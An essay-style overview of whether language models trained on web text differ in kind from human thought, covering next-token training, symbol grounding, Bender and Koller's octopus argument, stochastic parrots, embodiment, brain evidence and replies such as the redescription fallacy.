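# Whether an AI System That Generates Word Sequences from Web Text Differs in Kind from Human Thought

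## How a language model learns from web text, and what "different in kind" could mean

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. ChatGPT and its rivals use such models to generate text. Developers train the models mainly on human writing, most of it from the web, and the output is fluent enough that philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about how the process behind it compares with human thought. Some hold that the output differs in kind from human thought because human thought comes from perceiving and acting, while the model's output comes from other people's sentences. Others reply that the source of the training data does not settle whether a model thinks. An intermediate view is that the models may think, though not in the way people do.

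### From web pages to probabilities

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A language model's calculation works on tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own identifying number. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words are split into pieces that may not mean anything. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, then adjusts that list based on the surrounding text. For example, the list for "bat" can lose information about animals if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

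Take the sentence "The kettle boiled over." and suppose that each word, and the full stop, is one token. In training, the network computes probabilities for what follows "The", then for what follows "The kettle", and so on. The text itself supplies the right answer each time, so nobody has to label anything. The loss at each step is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. With invented probabilities:

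| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | kettle | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| The kettle | boiled | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The kettle boiled | over | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The kettle boiled over | . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. "Kettle" has a high loss because thousands of other words could have followed "The", and more training won't change that. The four losses average 2.7. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, here about 15, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it faced 15 equally likely tokens.

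Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the total loss of 10.8 is also minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole continuation, which is 1 in 50,000. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the model GPT-2, start from the same rule. For a text *x* made of tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, with the bar meaning "given":

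p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If an adjustment raises the probability of "over" from 0.20 to 0.25, the loss on that token drops from 1.61 to 1.39. After an enormous number of adjustments, the network gives high probabilities to what people are likely to have written. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so the kettle sentence counts the same whether or not there was ever a kettle, and a familiar falsehood can easily have a lower loss than a truth in unusual words.

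To generate text, the model does the same calculation, but there is no correct next token to compare the result against. Suppose that after "The kettle" the model gives "was" a probability of 0.15, "boiled" 0.10 and every other token less. A program can always take the most likely token, which produces the same text on every run, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that it picks "boiled" about one time in ten. It then adds the token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model and repeats.

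Developers call this first and largest stage of learning pretraining. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the training text and code often run to trillions of words, and the resulting base model can continue any text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, regards the average loss at this stage as a key to the whole course of AI progress. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he puts it at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. OpenAI measured these losses on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so they cannot be compared with losses on web prose.

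In posttraining, developers train the base model further on sample conversations, then on people's rankings of its answers, and more recently on problems whose answers a program can check. Rankings and checks reward a whole answer for being preferred or correct, whether or not anyone has written anything like it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads Pachocki's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from posttraining. The phrase "a system that generates word sequences from web text" therefore describes GPT-2 exactly but leaves out a good part of how a present-day assistant is made.

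### The argument over GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on February 14, 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes training it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Radford and colleagues built this collection, WebText, from pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. They kept only links with at least three points of approval from other users, as a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. After removing duplicates and all of Wikipedia, they had slightly over eight million documents. GPT-2 was not trained specifically to translate, but some of the pages quoted a French phrase and then translated it into English. The team guessed that a large enough model would learn such tasks because doing so lowers the loss. OpenAI also reported failures, including repetition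 and descriptions of fires burning under water. Even on topics that the training data covered well, only about half the samples were reasonable.

In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander treated GPT-2 as a clue to how people think. He described the brain as a prediction machine that forms a detailed model of the world by predicting the sense-data it will get next. For example, someone who reads "I'm going to the restaurant to get a bite to" fills in the missing word before consciously noticing a question. Alexander wrote that GPT-2 "works the same way", only much worse. Its Tolkien pastiche had the right heroes and rousing speeches but was inconsistent about whether there were one or two Rings.

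A machine learning researcher wrote back to Alexander that he or she still thought GPT-2 was a brute-force statistical pattern matcher that "blends up the internet" and returns a slurry. Alexander said he had resisted replying that the researcher's mother was one too, though it would have been true. He supported the point with a comparison to plagiarism. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence, a more careful one changes some words, another recasts the whole sentence, and the most careful keeps only the underlying concept, which nobody calls plagiarism. By this argument, people and GPT-2 both blend what they have taken in and differ only in how finely they blend it.

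The row of plagiarists is a ranking of outputs, though, and two systems can produce the same paraphrase in quite different ways. The retort also leaves out a difference in material, since Alexander describes people as blending experience, while GPT-2 had eight million web pages.

Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, read the same samples. They all looked normal when she skimmed them, and the press release and gossip item fit their genres, but she found errors when she read carefully. One text described a herd of unicorns as having one horn each and then four. Another, about rebuilding John F. Kennedy's brain, described the tissue as coming from his chest and gave a human brain a volume of one and a half cubic centimetres. Some of her acquaintances could not find anything wrong even when she asked them to look for flaws.

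Constantin connected this with *Better Babblers*, an older blog post by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson uses "babbling" for talk that rests mostly on low-order correlations, meaning which words tend to go together. After eighteen years of grading essays, he thought the median student learned mostly these correlations. His evidence is that most students get an exam question wrong when the right answer differs from the one the usual word associations suggest. So Constantin could agree with Alexander about much of human speech. But she disagreed about the rest, because people can also concentrate and reason explicitly, which she thought was generally beyond the machine learning of the time.

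These judgments all concerned GPT-2, which later models have long surpassed. The evidence was thin even then, consisting of samples that OpenAI's staff had picked by hand and the reactions of a few friends. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7 percent, while people score above 92 percent. The Hindustan Times reported that by November 2026 OpenAI's models had begun to resolve long-standing open problems in mathematics with some consistency, which careless reading cannot explain. GPT-2's story about four-horned unicorns is therefore no longer enough to support a claim about language models. But Alexander and the researcher also disagreed about what sort of difference they were discussing, and better models do not settle that.

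### Four things the phrase can mean

Two things differ in kind if they are different sorts of thing, and in degree if they have different amounts of a shared feature. Alexander's "how finely" is a difference in degree. People who assert a difference in kind may mean any of four things, and they can easily switch between them without noticing.

"Different in kind" may mean different in **origin**. A person's idea of a kettle comes from lifting kettles and getting scalded by them, as well as from talk. Whatever a text-only model has in place of that idea comes from sentences written by people who have handled kettles. This is hardly disputed for GPT-2. It is less clear-cut for current systems because, as Keller and Eisenmann note, many of the most powerful ones also process images and sound.

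They may mean a different **inner process**. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) describes the models' probabilistic character as "in complete contrast" to the recursive function that, it says, the human mind uses to build hierarchical thoughts. Melanie Mitchell, who works on AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, took a milder position on WBUR's *Brainwaves* in February 2026. She said that people do predict words, but their brains also do a lot more. An objection to the process doesn't depend on web text, because it would still apply if a developer trained the same network on readings from a robot's sensors.

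A third possibility is a difference in **content**, or subject matter. When a model gives "boiled" a high probability after "The kettle", something inside it might be about kettles and water, or only about the words "kettle" and "boiled". The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang take the second view. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) reports their claim that any beliefs a language model reasoned from would be about statistical patterns among English tokens, not about the world.

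Much of the dispute over content is about grounding, the connection between a symbol or inner state and the thing in the world it is about. Sensory grounding makes this connection through the senses. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in an AI system come to mean anything. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, summarizes the answer Harnad and others gave, that the symbol for red must be grounded in seeing red. If they are right, a system's content depends on its origin, because the symbols in a system with the wrong history are not about anything.

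Finally, people may mean that the output is **not thought at all**, and that nothing in the system judges or believes anything, even if the text reads as though it does. Chalmers counts judging, wondering, believing and desiring as thinking. Gottlieb and colleagues add that thinking also requires moving from one thought to another. Stoljar and Zhang conclude that language models don't think.

Whether a system thinks in this sense is a separate question from whether it is conscious, meaning whether it feels like anything to be that system. A geographer in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can be entirely nonconscious, and anyone who agrees can ask whether a model thinks without asking whether it feels anything. A philosopher who holds that all thought is conscious cannot separate the two questions, and has to defend the link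 between thought and consciousness first.

One of these differences does not entail another. A sparrow hatches and flaps its wings, while an airliner is built in a factory and has jet engines and fixed wings, yet both fly. Turing also allowed for a difference in process without a difference in kind. In his imitation game, a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person through typed messages alone. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he considers the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but do it so differently from a person that it would fail the game. He called the objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine passes.

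Whether a bird or an aircraft flies depends on what happens in the air, but membership in some other kinds depends on history. A forged banknote may match a real one fibre for fibre and still not be money, because the wrong people printed it. So the comparison between birds and aircraft doesn't settle whether thinking is more like flying or more like being legal tender. Chalmers takes it to be more like flying, since he holds that Martians could think in a way very different from ours. He grants that researchers might someday discover a hidden essence in human thinking that ties it to the senses, but he sees no compelling candidate for one.

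It takes almost no argument to show that a text-only model's word sequences differ in origin from human thought. That difference is of little interest by itself, since birds and airliners also have different origins, yet both fly. Those who say that the model differs in kind from human thought need to show either that its thoughts have different content or that it has no thoughts. Both claims require a further premise, such as that words have meaning only through perception.

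Their opponents need only show that that step fails. They can concede the difference in origin, and even a difference in process, without having to show that any model thinks. An author who also claims that a model thinks has much more to prove. The view in between depends on process. Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that if language models think at all, they move from one thought to the next only by association and never infer. Such a model would be a thinker but would still differ in kind from a human one.

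## The case that words learned only from words are not thought

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad compared learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary to riding a merry-go-round, because each definition leads only to more characters and the learner never reaches what any of them mean. He thought an adult might manage it with great difficulty. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, but they already speak a language and know what sort of things people write about. He thought it was impossible for someone with no first language.

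Harnad was criticizing the AI of his day, which used explicit rules to rearrange symbols only by their shape. Such a program might contain the symbol HORSE and rules that link it to ANIMAL and HOOF. The programmer knows what these stand for, but nothing in the program connects HORSE to horses. Harnad called the symbol's meaning parasitic on the meanings in people's heads, like the meaning of the words in a book.

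His remedy was to build the meanings of words up from the senses. A person who looks at horses forms inner copies of the shapes they cast on the retina, which are enough to tell two views apart. With practice, the person also learns to pick out the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and the name "horse" attaches to those features. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way, but has never seen a zebra, could recognize one at first sight after hearing that it is a horse with stripes. Harnad therefore accepts that people can learn a great deal from words, and requires only that some words get their connection to the world in another way.

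Harnad was criticizing symbolic systems, though, and a language model is a neural network, which he classed as non-symbolic. He wanted to use neural networks to find the features that distinguish a horse, but he had in mind networks that receive sensory input, and a text-only model receives only tokens. Web text is much richer than a dictionary, since it includes stories, instructions, quarrels and eyewitness reports. The dictionary example therefore raises the problem for language models but doesn't settle it.

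### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on the form of language, such as GPT-2, cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text, so their argument is about pretraining.

Form, in their terms, is whatever anyone can observe of language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. A communicative intent is what a speaker is trying to do with the words, such as pass on information, get someone to act, or just be sociable. It is about something outside language, which may be an imaginary world or a bank account as well as a window that needs opening. Meaning is the relation between form and intent. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of communicative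 intents, then

M ⊆ E × I

*M* is therefore a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that people can use *e* to evoke. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*.

Expressions also have a standing meaning, *s*, which stays the same whoever uses them. If somebody calls "The kettle's boiled" from the kitchen, the standing meaning is that the water in a certain kettle has boiled, while the intent may be to get someone else to make the tea. A language such as English supplies a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, between expressions and standing meanings. The listener uses *C* to get from the words to *s*, then works out *i* from the situation and guesses about the speaker. Bender and Koller assume only that standing meanings can be interpreted in some way, such as by testing whether they are true of a model of the world. They don't choose between theories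 of what standing meanings are.

A text-only model gets expressions (*e*) without the communicative intents (*i*) or standing meanings (*s*) paired with them. This is like having a phrasebook with the right-hand column torn off. A reader given more pages of the left-hand column could learn which phrases tend to occur together, but Bender and Koller hold that the reader could never learn from them what the phrases are for.

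Their thought experiment puts a hyper-intelligent octopus, O, in this position. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange typed messages through an underwater cable, which O taps. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will answer A. It also notices that certain words appear in similar places and may be interchangeable.

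One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. This works at first because A and B mostly exchanged small talk, and replies to small talk only have to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks how B's turned out. O has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it could not build one even with the materials in front of it. But the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, which B used to answer with "Cool idea, great job!" O sends the same reply, which may well satisfy A. According to Bender and Koller, this is because A assumes that a person wrote the reply and supplies all the meaning and intent herself.

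Finally, a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. O would have to connect "bear" and "sticks" to real things and work out what someone could do with them, and nothing in its training has prepared it for that. Bender and Koller say that O would fail the Turing test here.

Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2 in December 2019, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" According to *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an appendix to their paper makes the bolder prediction that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". This soon proved wrong. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, could reliably add two-digit numbers after seeing a few worked examples.

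The failed prediction doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, since O might produce the right answers without knowing what they are about. They use this defence when they discuss machine translation. They admit that if a system trained only on separate texts in two languages translated as well as one trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. If they can explain any success this way, no test of performance can count against their position, and the bear example no longer counts in its favour.

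"Climbing towards NLU" also gives a weak answer to the suggestion that enormous amounts of text might be enough. It argues that people constantly have new things to say, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that O can only memorize, though in the paper's own story O generalizes from mangos to coconuts. The paper also says that whatever O learns is a reflection of A and B's intents and of the meaning relation. The pattern in their expressions exists because of the intents behind them, and it is an open question how much of those intents a good enough learner could recover from the pattern.

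Two further cases in the paper show more clearly what information is missing. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no inputs or outputs, and must then say what a program does when it runs. In the other, a model gets English text and a set of photographs, with nothing to link the two, and must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that the tests are unfair but say this is the point, because someone who knows Java can run a program and someone who knows English can talk about a picture.

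Colleagues pointed out that real code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn some of Java's meaning from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. They made a similar allowance for training on photographs or on data that labels how sentences are related. Their argument therefore does not clearly cover a present-day assistant that has learned from pictures or checked answers.

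The octopus is also an odd stand-in for a system that may not think at all. It gets lonely, plans a deception and carries it out. It has no English, but it has spent its life seeing and touching things under water and presumably has plenty of thoughts about them. Even if Bender and Koller are right that O doesn't understand A, concluding that a language model doesn't think requires a further argument. The obvious one is that the model has no such experience, so if it has not learned what words are about, there is nothing else for its thoughts to be about.

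### The stochastic parrot and Bender's later statements

The best-known phrase in the dispute, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), a paper mainly about the social harms of large models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine, with no reference to meaning.

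Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that readers supply the coherence they find in a model's output. When two people talk, each keeps track of what the other believes and intends. Readers do much the same with an author they have never met, and they can't easily stop when the text comes from a machine. The researchers conclude that a model's text has no basis in communicative intent, in any model of the world or in any model of the reader's state of mind. Their reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine cannot do so.

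That is a plausible reason to deny that the system has intent, but not to deny that it has any model of the world. A system that does not intend to communicate with anyone might still build a model of what the text describes, if the model helps it predict the text. Researchers can test this part of the claim by looking for such a model inside a network.

"Parrot" also suggests verbatim repetition, and journalists sometimes explain it that way. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* quotes one of the 2021 authors, who uses "parroting" for the way models learn in pretraining. This usage leaves open what the network has to build internally to predict well.

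In 2025 Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, a book disputing the AI industry's claims. When the Spanish edition came out the next February, Bender repeated the argument from form in an El País interview, *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026). She said that people who know a language well stop noticing its form and seem to experience the meaning directly. So when they read text from ChatGPT or Gemini, she argued, they can't help imagining a mind behind it, though there are only numbers. In November she told El Español, in *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), that this mind does not exist. She blamed part of the illusion on design choices, such as having a system write "I" and showing the moving dots that usually mean someone is typing.

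Bender's account of reading explains why people would see a mind in the text even if there were none. Readers have the same reflex with a letter from a friend, who does have a mind. The account is therefore a reason not to treat the reader's impression as evidence for a mind, but it is not evidence against one. The "only numbers" objection applies to any digital system, including one that has learned from cameras and a robot arm, so it is not a problem specific to learning from text.

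Bender and Inie (2026) make the most direct claim of a difference in kind in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*. They describe the systems as probabilistic automation with important limitations that make them "fundamentally different from human cognition". They object to saying that someone "asked" a chatbot a question or that it "told" them the answer, because these verbs imply an ability and a desire to communicate. They add that even flawless performance of a task that people associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. In 2020, Bender and Koller had expected a model trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive test. With test results ruled out as evidence, the case depends entirely on the theoretical argument about form and meaning.

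### Learning "cup" with one's hands

Another version of the case emphasizes what bodies do more than what speakers intend. A small child learns "cup" while handling cups. She misjudges how heavy one is and drops it. She calls a jug a cup and someone corrects her. By the time she uses the word reliably, it is tied to a grip, to being thirsty and to what other people expect of her. On this view, those ties are a large part of what the word means, and a written description can't replace them, just as nobody learns to ride a bicycle by reading about it.

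In *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020), Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy of New York University compared language models with what psychologists know about word meaning. They argued that the models of the time predicted fairly well which words people find similar, but were too closely tied to patterns in text and too loosely tied to the desires, goals and beliefs that people express with words. Lake and Murphy hold that word meanings must be grounded in perception and action. They also discuss better ways to ground a model, so they see this as a problem that engineers could address.

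Work on robots suggests what such grounding would involve. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) points out that a verb covers both seeing an action and doing it, so a system that can only classify videos of people pushing things has at most half the meaning of "push". The article describes a 1997 program that learned verbs as control routines for a robot arm. A later scheme by the researcher Deb Roy links the word "blue" to the routine that turns the robot's gaze towards an object. Nouns need action too, since "ball" differs from "round" partly in what one can do with a ball.

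This works well for "push" and "ball", but there is no obvious arm movement for "Tuesday", "mortgage" or "square root". Defenders can reply, as Harnad did about the zebra, that people build the meanings of such words from words that are connected to the senses. On this view, the most basic words in a vocabulary require action, but people can do a lot of thinking with words they have learned only through other words.

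The philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun drew a stronger conclusion in their 2022 essay *AI and the Limits of Language*. They argued that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, however long it was trained, because most of what people know, and everything that animals know, is not in words. Their claim is mainly about how much such a system would miss, and a system that misses most of what a person knows might still think about the rest.

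The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and the psychologist Marek McGann get closer to a difference in kind in *Large Models of What?* (2024). They take the enactivist view that minds exist in the activity of a living body dealing with its surroundings. They see language as something people do together and text as only a trace of it, so no collection of text could capture all of language. They also argue that a speaker has a body and takes part in a relationship where something is at stake, and they find neither in a language model. By their definition of language, a model does not have it, whatever text it produces. But this conclusion depends heavily on that definition, and someone who accepts that a model takes no part in the shared activity could still ask whether it thinks.

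Bender and Koller summarize research on children that lends some support to this case. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. In another study, toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen.

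These findings are good evidence that small children need company to learn a language, but much weaker evidence about machines. The observation about German television was made in passing in a study of something else. Television also has pictures, so if the children learned nothing from it, what they lacked was another person's attention, which a camera would not give a language model. And no child reads trillions of words, so a child's failure to learn from a small amount of passive exposure is little evidence of what a network could learn from a vast amount.

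Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, who met at an August 2025 workshop on links between neuroscience and AI, take a cautious version of the same view in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026). They hypothesize that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. The body can be physical or simulated, but it must sense its surroundings, act on them and deal with the results. They suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that embodiment may be the way to actual general intelligence. Their main reason is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. But those agents are also all made of living cells and evolved, so the examples can't show which of these features matters.

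### Language and thought in the brain

Some neuroscientists doubt that fluent text is a sign of thought because the brain systems humans use for language seem to be separate from most of those they use for thinking. This argument does not depend on grounding.

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson set out the evidence in a 2024 *Nature* article, *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Part of it comes from brain scans. A network of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds strongly when people read or listen to sentences, but little or not at all when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or work out what somebody else believes.

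The rest of the evidence comes mainly from people with brain damage. A severe stroke can destroy most of the brain's language areas and cause global aphasia, which leaves a person almost unable to understand or produce sentences. Some people with this condition can still add and subtract, solve logic problems, find their way around and reason about what another person is thinking. Fedorenko and her co-authors also describe the reverse pattern, in which people with certain genetic or psychiatric conditions speak fluently but reason poorly. This reverse pattern is more relevant to language models because it means that a mind can produce good sentences without reasoning well.

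Kyle Mahowald, Fedorenko and others applied this to AI in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, also from 2024. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is command of a language's rules and regularities, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language to get something done. Formal competence includes making a verb agree with a distant subject. Functional competence, such as explaining why a tower of blocks will fall over, draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. They judged that the models had become very good at the formal side but were still patchy on the functional side. Later models' results in mathematics have made that judgment out of date, but the distinction is still useful because it explains why fluent prose alone was never good evidence of reasoning.

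A network trained on language may contain more than a language system. The scans show how an adult brain divides up its work, but a neural network has no such division when training starts, and gradient descent adjusts its weights in whatever way lowers the loss. People write down sums, plans, excuses and guesses about one another, so the text carries traces of every brain system that helped produce it. To predict what follows "7 × 8 =", a network can memorize the answer, but for long sums it does better if it has some way of calculating. Mahowald and his co-authors allowed for this, and suggested that separate parts for language and reasoning might be built into a model or emerge in training.

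The people with aphasia had also learned to speak before their strokes. Their cases show that adults can reason without the language network, but not whether language helped them develop that ability. Fellous and colleagues write that language expresses thought but is not synonymous with it, yet they leave open how separate the two must be in an AI system. The evidence from the brain therefore rules out inferring that a model thinks because it writes well, but showing that it does not think would require examining the model itself.

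### The argument laid out

The main argument from grounding can be put in six steps, with the disagreement over each premise beside it.

1. A text-only model learns from the form of language and from nothing else. This is true by definition of a text-only model in pretraining. People disagree about how far it applies to present-day systems, which also learn from checked answers, images and sometimes action.
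2. What a word means depends on its relation to something outside language, such as an object, an action or a speaker's intent. Nearly everyone accepts some version of this for words like "kettle". The dispute is over whether a model could inherit the relation from the people who wrote its training text, so that its words refer to kettles because theirs did.
3. Nobody can recover that relation from form alone. Here the evidence includes what people born blind know about colour, and experiments that look inside networks for representations of the things a text describes.
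4. So a text-only model has not learned what its words mean. This follows from the first three steps.
5. A system thinks only if its inner states are about something, and a text-only model could get such states only by learning what words mean. Philosophers such as Chalmers, who doubt that thinking needs the senses, press hardest here. A model might have thoughts about numbers or logical structure, for example, without any link to objects in the world.
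6. So a text-only model does not think.

People who think the source of the data doesn't settle the question usually dispute the third or fifth step, where a fact about training becomes a conclusion about what the trained system can do. The view that models associate but never infer doesn't depend on any of the steps, since it is compatible with a model having thoughts about kettles.

This argument differs from John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), though the two are easily confused. Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook, answering Chinese questions by matching the shapes of characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese, and he concluded that no computer understands anything just by running a program. For Searle, it makes no difference whether the rules came from Chinese scholars or years of robot experience, and if a camera fed the room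 more symbols, he would still only be matching shapes. Bender and Koller make the narrower complaint that even the training of a language model uses only form, and they accept that other kinds of data could help. They also expect the model's answers to reveal its lack of understanding, while Searle assumes the answers are perfect. Bender has since moved somewhat closer to Searle's position. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it an unfounded assumption that learning and intelligence are computable at all, a doubt that would apply to a robot as much as to GPT-2.

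## The case that the source of the training data does not settle whether thinking occurs

There are 8,100 sums of two whole numbers from 10 to 99, counting 12 + 30 and 30 + 12 separately. One network could learn them by storing 8,100 answers. Another could learn to add the units, carry the one where necessary and add the tens. If both always give the right answer a probability of 1, both have a loss of zero, so someone who knew only the training data, the training rule and the final loss could not tell them apart. To find out, that person would have to try a sum from outside the set, such as 467 + 385, or look inside the networks.

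Some people argue that the source of a network's training data doesn't settle whether it thinks. They say the answer depends on what the network does when it runs, unless thinking turns out to require a particular past. The fact that a network learned by predicting web text therefore does not entail that it does not think. That conclusion needs a further premise, either about what such training can build inside a network or about what thinking is. People who make this argument can still accept that the training may be good evidence about what goes on inside the network.

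### The redescription fallacy

Developers pretrain language models to reduce their error in predicting the next token. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from this that the models only predict tokens and therefore cannot reason. They argue that the inference ignores posttraining, which optimizes a model for something other than predicting text, and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does.

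The point about posttraining does not apply to GPT-2 or any other base model. The confusion about objectives matters more because it affects claims about every model. When GPT-2 continued a French phrase with its English translation, it was both predicting what came next on a web page and translating, so it is wrong to say that it was only predicting.

In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of AI cognition, Cappelen and Dever (2025) also object to the word "just". They call it a fallacy to move from "a model is X" to "a model is just X", since Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player. A more careful sceptic could add the premise that prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this, and that the sceptic has assumed the conclusion if "everything" leaves out understanding a question. Their example of a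 hundred-dollar bill, which is more than dyed linen and cotton, is awkward for their case because whether the bill is money depends on who printed it.

Millière and Buckner point out that complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, gives provable limits on what the usual kind of language model can compute, whatever text it was trained on. They also accept that a surprising ability often has a mundane explanation in the training data. For example, a model that produces plausible chess moves is less impressive if its training text contained thousands of chess games.

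Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, look more closely at what the prediction objective involves. Let *L* be the set of strings in the training text, and for any token *t*, collect the strings that *t* completes:

∂ₜL = {s : s followed by t is in L}

Gomes and Shyam define the derivative of a language *L* for a token *t* as the set of strings that belong to *L* once *t* is added to the end. If *L* contains "the kettle boiled" and "the pot boiled", the derivative for "boiled" contains "the kettle" and "the pot". In each training example, the input is a string from such a set and the right answer is *t*. Training therefore takes sentences apart from the right, one token at a time, which is also a known way to prove that a string belongs to a formal language. Gomes and Shyam conclude that next-token prediction is a way to acquire a language and implies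 nothing about how the system then uses it. Knowing which strings belong to English is much less than thinking, and they say their argument implies nothing positive about what current systems can do.

### Do people also just predict?

Scott Alexander, who had compared GPT-2 with a dreaming brain in 2019, returned to the subject in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. The journalist Kelsey Piper had written that posttraining makes AI systems more than next-token predictors, and commenters had objected that this only adds layers to a machine that basically predicts tokens. Alexander answered that they were confusing levels, and that the same levels exist in people:

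| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What designed the learner | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which want profit |
| How the learner learns | By predicting the next sense-datum | By predicting the next token |
| What the learning builds | A model of the world and ways of thinking | Probably also a model of the world |

Evolution shaped the human brain by favouring whatever helped people reproduce, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use the same brain to choose celibacy. Alexander makes a similar point about learning within a lifetime, again relying on predictive coding, the neuroscientific idea that the brain is a prediction machine. In his admittedly oversimplified example, a child learns addition partly because it is the only way to predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is".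 But an adult adding up a bill carries the one without feeling that they are predicting anything, and Alexander sees no reason to expect a model's inner workings to look like prediction either.

His evidence from inside a model is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text should break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction in the strictest sense. The researchers found that Claude represents the relevant quantities along spiral curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. This is a good counterexample to the idea that a model merely looks up which token tends to follow which. It is weaker evidence of thought, because a simple mechanism like a typewriter's bell can also track the length of a line.

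Alexander calls the match between the two kinds of prediction very close but "not exact". It has at least two gaps. A baby who pushes a cup off the table changes what it will see next, but nothing the network does during pretraining changes the next line of the text. And even if brains learn by predicting, people may do things with language that prediction does not explain.

Reading provides a test of this. Most readers of the sentence "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion" first assume that the hiker found a dog, and have to change their minds at "was". Adding "that" after "found" prevents the misreading. One influential theory explains the extra difficulty entirely by the surprisal of "was". Surprisal is the same quantity as the loss in training, though psychologists usually measure it in bits, where each additional bit halves the probability.

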